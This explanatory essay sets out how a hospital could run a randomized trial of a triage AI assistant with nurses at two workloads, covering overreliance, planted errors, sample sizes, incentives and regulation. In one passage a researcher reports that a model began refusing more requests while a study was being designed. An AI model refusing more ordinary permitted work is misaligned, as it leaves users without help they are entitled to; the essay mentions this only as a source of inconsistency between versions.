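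*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. One is to choose a single main outcome before the trial, along with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The hospital might choose the share of urgent patients whom nurses tell to wait, and decide to use the assistant on busy evenings if it lowers that share by at least two percentage points without lengthening the average wait. If the hospital picked the outcome afterwards, it would be more likely to mistake a chance result for a real effect. Nobody has yet checked whether trials that follow these guidelines give better results.

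### Nurses, cases and a fixed version of the assistant

The participants should be triage nurses with the same mix of experience as the hospital's own staff, although recruiting them is expensive. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how access to AI changes people's performance. One had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Nursing students would be a poor substitute here, because they would feel more pressure than experienced nurses at four minutes per patient and would be worse at spotting bad advice.

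Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The hospital can measure this beforehand, give everyone the same practice with the assistant, and spread skilled and unskilled users evenly across the groups.

The hospital could use recorded interviews with actors as the cases, basing them on past patients whose outcomes it knows. A panel of doctors would agree on the right decision for each case without seeing the assistant's suggestion. The nurses should type their own notes, because a test on complete records would probably overstate the assistant's accuracy on a busy evening.

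The evaluation must include some urgent cases for which the assistant wrongly suggests "can wait". In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) hypothesize, without data, that clinicians treat a low-risk score or the absence of an alert as reassurance, especially when they trust the system and are short of time. They also argue that the resulting harm is hard to trace, because an incident report would record the clinician's oversight but not that the system gave no warning. The hospital should therefore save every suggestion, including every "can wait", during and after the trial.

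The assistant has to stay the same throughout the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the researcher's team was still designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If that happened halfway through the hospital's trial, the first and last nurses would have tested different assistants. The hospital should get the supplier to guarantee a fixed version and log the version number with each suggestion.

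### Two paces, with and without the assistant

The trial tests nurses alone and with the assistant, at both eight and 15 patients an hour. The hospital also runs the assistant alone, on notes that nurses typed at each pace. The results in this table are invented.

| Urgent patients told to wait | Eight patients an hour | 15 patients an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 10% | 16% |
| Assistant alone, on nurses' notes | 7% | 12% |
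| Nurse with assistant | 8% | 11% |

The assistant helps nurses by two points in ordinary hours and five on busy evenings. On busy evenings, nurses with the assistant also do better than the assistant alone. If the hospital had tested the assistant only on notes from ordinary hours, it would have compared 11% with 7% and wrongly concluded that nurses were making the evening results worse.

Nurses in every condition should use the same screen, with the suggestion panel left blank for those working without the AI. Otherwise, a clearer layout could account for part of the gain attributed to the AI.

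Finding out whether workload changes the benefit takes far more data than finding out whether there is a benefit. Suppose the trial collects N decisions, split equally among the four conditions, and σ is the standard deviation of a single decision's score. If the decisions are independent, then

standard error of the average benefit = 2σ / √N

standard error of the difference between the two benefits = 4σ / √N

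The standard error of the difference in benefit between evening and morning is twice that of the average benefit, so the trial needs four times as many decisions to detect a difference as large as the average benefit. If the difference is only half that size, the trial needs 16 times as many. A hospital that can't recruit enough nurses for this can still estimate the benefit on busy evenings, which is what it needs for its decision, but it wouldn't know with confidence whether the assistant helps more in the evening than in the morning.

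Asking nurses for a first answer would reveal negative consultations, but it also changes how people use advice. If the hospital does not plan to require a first answer in daily use, it should collect first answers from a separate group.

### A registered trial that crosses difficulty with correctness

Cao's trial, registered in August 2026, uses a computer-generated schedule to determine whether each task is easy or difficult and whether its AI recommendation is right or wrong. Varying both separates the effects of harder work from those of worse advice. Cao plans to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States.

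Each participant will complete eight tasks, for a total of up to 4,800 answers, or about 1,200 for each combination if the schedule divides them evenly. If accuracy is near 50% and wrong advice lowers it by about eight points more on difficult tasks than on easy ones, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Cao's public registration leaves the entry for the smallest detectable effect blank.

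The trial lists only two outcomes, accuracy (the main one) and confidence. Without a rating of mental demand, it can't show that participants felt more cognitive load on the difficult tasks. A difficult task also differs from a busy shift because participants may have unlimited time to solve it. The hospital's trial should use the same cases at both paces, so that the evening patients are no harder than the morning ones.

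### Checking that the load was felt

After each session, nurses should rate mental demand and time pressure. The hospital should compare these ratings between the two paces only among nurses working alone, because the assistant might reduce the load the hospital is trying to measure. The hospital can also log how long each patient took, how often the nurse opened the earlier records, and how many patients were waiting.

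If nurses rate both paces as equally demanding and have nobody waiting at either, the trial has not tested a crowded evening. A pilot with a few nurses would show this early enough to add arrivals or phone calls.

### Incentives

No patient comes to harm in a simulation, so nurses' pay should reflect some of the consequences their errors would have in practice. If the hospital thinks that missing one urgent patient is as bad as sending ten others to a doctor needlessly, each missed patient should reduce the bonus ten times as much as each needless referral. The bonus should also fall a little for each minute that patients wait. Paying nurses only for the number of patients they process would reward them for accepting the AI's suggestions without reading them.

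*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers reward participants in experiments on decisions with AI, argues that researchers should match incentives to the study's aims and document them. Nurses also have motives besides these rewards. If they suspect that their manager will see their scores, they may check more carefully than they would on the ward, so the hospital should keep individual results from managers and tell participants that it will do so.

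### Rare errors

An assistant that errs on 2% of cases gives researchers very few errors to study. A nurse would encounter ten errors in 500 patients on average, and in a session of 100 patients she would have a 13% chance of encountering none. Collecting ten errors at each pace would take about 96 hours per nurse, 63 at the slower pace and 33 at the faster. Even then, if she accepted five of the ten errors at one pace, her true rate of overreliance at that pace could plausibly be from 19% to 81%.

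One solution is to recruit more nurses and pool their decisions. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 45% in ordinary hours to 55% on busy evenings. At each pace, it needs about 390 decisions with wrong advice, and therefore 19,500 cases. If each nurse handles 100 cases at each pace, the study needs 195 nurses for about 19 hours each. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which would raise the number of wrong-advice decisions needed at each pace from 390 to about 660. This approach keeps the assistant's accuracy realistic, but few hospitals could afford it. By comparison, the median sample in the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people.

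Another option is to choose cases on which the AI is likely to fail. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, or 62%, so a participant would see ten errors in about 16 questions. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong.

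Cases chosen this way leave out the AI's confident errors, which may be the most persuasive. These cases may also be harder for people than ordinary ones. Anyone who sees feedback on a run of them will soon learn to distrust the assistant.

The hospital could also plant errors by reversing the assistant's suggestion on ten of every 100 cases. A nurse would see ten errors in about 83 cases, which takes less than six hours at the busy pace. But the assistant's error rate would rise from 2% to 12%. Under the rule for when a check is worth its time, the benefit of a check is proportional to the error rate, so checking would be worth six times as much in the trial as on the ward. A nurse who realizes this will check more during the trial, so the hospital will underestimate how much she over-relies on the assistant in daily use.

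*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors participants saw and whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks, then measured how much participants would bid to use the AI. The paper predicted that more errors would reduce use, and that errors on easy tasks would reduce it more than errors on hard ones. The hospital could run a similar check by planting errors at different rates for two groups of nurses and comparing how they respond.

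| Approach | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| More nurses | Accuracy stays at 98% | Thousands of cases at each pace |
| Cases chosen for difficulty | Many real errors in a short session | Leaves out confident errors, and trust may fall |
| Planted errors | The hospital controls the number and type | Lowers accuracy, and requires deception |

As a compromise, the hospital could run the assistant on 20,000 past records, which should yield about 400 real errors, and show each nurse only a few of these among many correct suggestions. Real errors are more convincing than random reversals, and spreading all 400 across the nurses keeps the result from depending on a few odd cases. The hospital could give the most weight to how each nurse responds to the first error she is shown, before errors have changed her trust in the assistant.

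Planting errors requires approval from an ethics committee. The consent form can warn nurses that some suggestions will be wrong, without saying how many. Afterwards, the researchers should ask the nurses whether they suspected anything, then show them which suggestions were false and how accurate the assistant really is. A nurse who left without this explanation might distrust a good assistant on her next shift. The hospital should plant errors only in simulations.

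### Long sessions, order and carry-over

A long series of similar decisions may itself make people careless. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation, with an AI prediction shown above the text. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction. Among people who did all 50 in one session, the fitted overreliance rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, and the time spent per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

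Some participants instead did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If long sessions caused the overreliance, these people should have relied less on wrong predictions, but overreliance rose for those who also saw explanations and fell only slightly for those who didn't. Participants found the repeated sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. They may also have come to trust an AI that was right 80% of the time, as people would at work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause remains unclear.

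In the hospital evaluation, boredom could be mistaken for an effect of workload. If every nurse worked at the ordinary pace first and the busy pace second, overreliance might be higher at the busy pace only because the nurses were bored by then. Half the nurses should start at the ordinary pace and half at the busy pace, and the analysis should track overreliance from block to block.

Balancing the order of the sessions doesn't remove carry-over if one pace affects later behavior more than the other. Suppose nurses accept 40% of wrong suggestions at the ordinary pace and 55% at the busy pace, but those who start at the busy pace keep hurrying and accept 50% when they switch to the ordinary one. The average at the ordinary pace is then 45%, and the measured effect of workload shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10. The timed puzzles showed signs of carry-over within an hour. Putting the sessions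 on different days should help, and comparing only the first sessions avoids carry-over between them.

Habits also take time to form, so the hospital could hold four sessions over four weeks. In the last session, it could lower the assistant's accuracy without warning to see whether nurses notice. Short tests without the assistant at the start and end would show whether the nurses' own judgement had slipped.

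In longer trials, nurses may tell colleagues about the planted errors, and nurses in the group without the assistant may consult a chatbot on their phones. Researchers in the interviews suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and a period at the end when participants can admit without penalty that they broke the rules.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first session, the hospital should publish its main outcome, its sample size and its rules for excluding participants. It should keep nurses who ignore the assistant in the assisted group's results, because some will ignore it on the ward too. The published plan should also state how much time participants will have. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that readers often can't tell from developers' reports on their models whether people had a day or a week for a task.

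*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes the opposite view of such trials. After a trial run of its protocol, the research team concluded that statistical tests made little sense for this kind of study, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The team argues that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

The hospital does need a verdict, since it has to switch the assistant on or leave it off. But description would help explain the result. If nurses miss urgent patients because they never scroll down to the assistant's reasons, a recording of their screens will show this in a way that an error rate can't. The pilot is a good time to collect such descriptions, because ten nurses are enough to discover a confusing screen but far too few to estimate a small difference.

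### The case for testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that AI researchers should routinely evaluate people and AI as a team. Most benchmarks compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so they have little reason to build systems that ask useful questions, admit doubt or adapt to their users. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best partner, because people had trouble predicting its errors.

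They also argue more broadly that benchmarks of this kind steer developers towards replacing workers, which could lower wages and increase inequality. That depends on how strongly benchmarks shape products, which the paper does not measure. The hospital doesn't need to settle this question to accept that testing the assistant alone won't show how its nurses will use it.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and hire participants through specialist firms, as drug companies do for clinical trials. They cite LMArena, a leaderboard built on crowdsourced votes, as proof that human judgements can be collected on a large scale. LMArena is a weak comparison for triage, because getting a visitor to vote for one of two chatbot answers costs far less than having a nurse work for 19 hours at a fixed pace.

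Delay is a harder objection to answer. Developers release models so often that a six-month trial may finish after the supplier has replaced the model, and researchers can't simply rerun a trial with people on each new model, as they can with a benchmark. This is one reason Kulveit and colleagues would reserve real participants for systems close to release.

People also vary in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to repeat. Kulveit and colleagues recommend larger samples and having each person work in every condition, though working in one condition can affect how a person performs in the next. They also suggest testing how well an AI system adapts to different people. Some of this variation matters to the hospital. If the assistant helps experienced nurses and misleads new ones, an average could show no effect while the new nurses' patients came to harm.

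For a first trial, the paper proposes giving software developers real problems from open-source projects. The trial would compare developers alone, AI alone, developers working alongside the AI, and developers reviewing its work afterwards. The design doesn't vary workload, but a deadline or a queue of problems would be easy to add.

### Tests for every release and tests before deployment

Some tests take little enough work that the hospital can repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model. It can run the new version on a fixed set of cases, including notes that nurses typed in a hurry, and list every case where the suggestion changes. It can also predict how well nurses will do with the new version by combining that version's accuracy with the rates at which nurses accepted right and wrong advice in the last trial.

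That prediction fails if the new version makes different kinds of errors. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and nurses caught half of them and missed ten. The new version corrects 12 of those errors but adds nine on patients with normal vital signs, where nurses have learned to trust it and catch only a tenth of its errors. Its accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.3%, but nurses now miss about 12 errors.

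| When | Test |
|---|---|
| Every release | Assistant alone on fixed cases, including hurried notes; list of changed suggestions; simulated users |
| New kinds of error, or a new screen | Short session with about 20 nurses at the busy pace |
| Before first use, or before a new use such as children's triage | Full trial at both paces, over several sessions |
| After deployment | Logs of suggestions and decisions, and a sample of cases repeated without the assistant |

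A session with 20 nurses is meant to catch large problems, such as a new layout that hides the patient's age, but it can't measure overreliance precisely.

### Official requirements

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A supplier could try to meet this requirement with a warning or a training course. The article sets no acceptable rate of overreliance and does not require a trial under realistic workload, but it does call for oversight measures that suit the risks and the context of use. A hospital could reasonably argue that a crowded evening is part of that context.

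These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The date for a particular assistant may depend on how the law classifies it, because the Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, but the National Law Review includes medical devices among the regulated products.

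US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its 2022 guidance on such software, the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because users lack time to consider other information. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so suppliers of triage software should check their products against the newer version.

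The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 that evaluations involving people use participants who represent the relevant population. In 2024 NIST launched a programme called ARIA, which combines tests of a model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and field tests in which people use it under realistic conditions. A realistic field test of the triage assistant would have to include a workload of 15 patients an hour.
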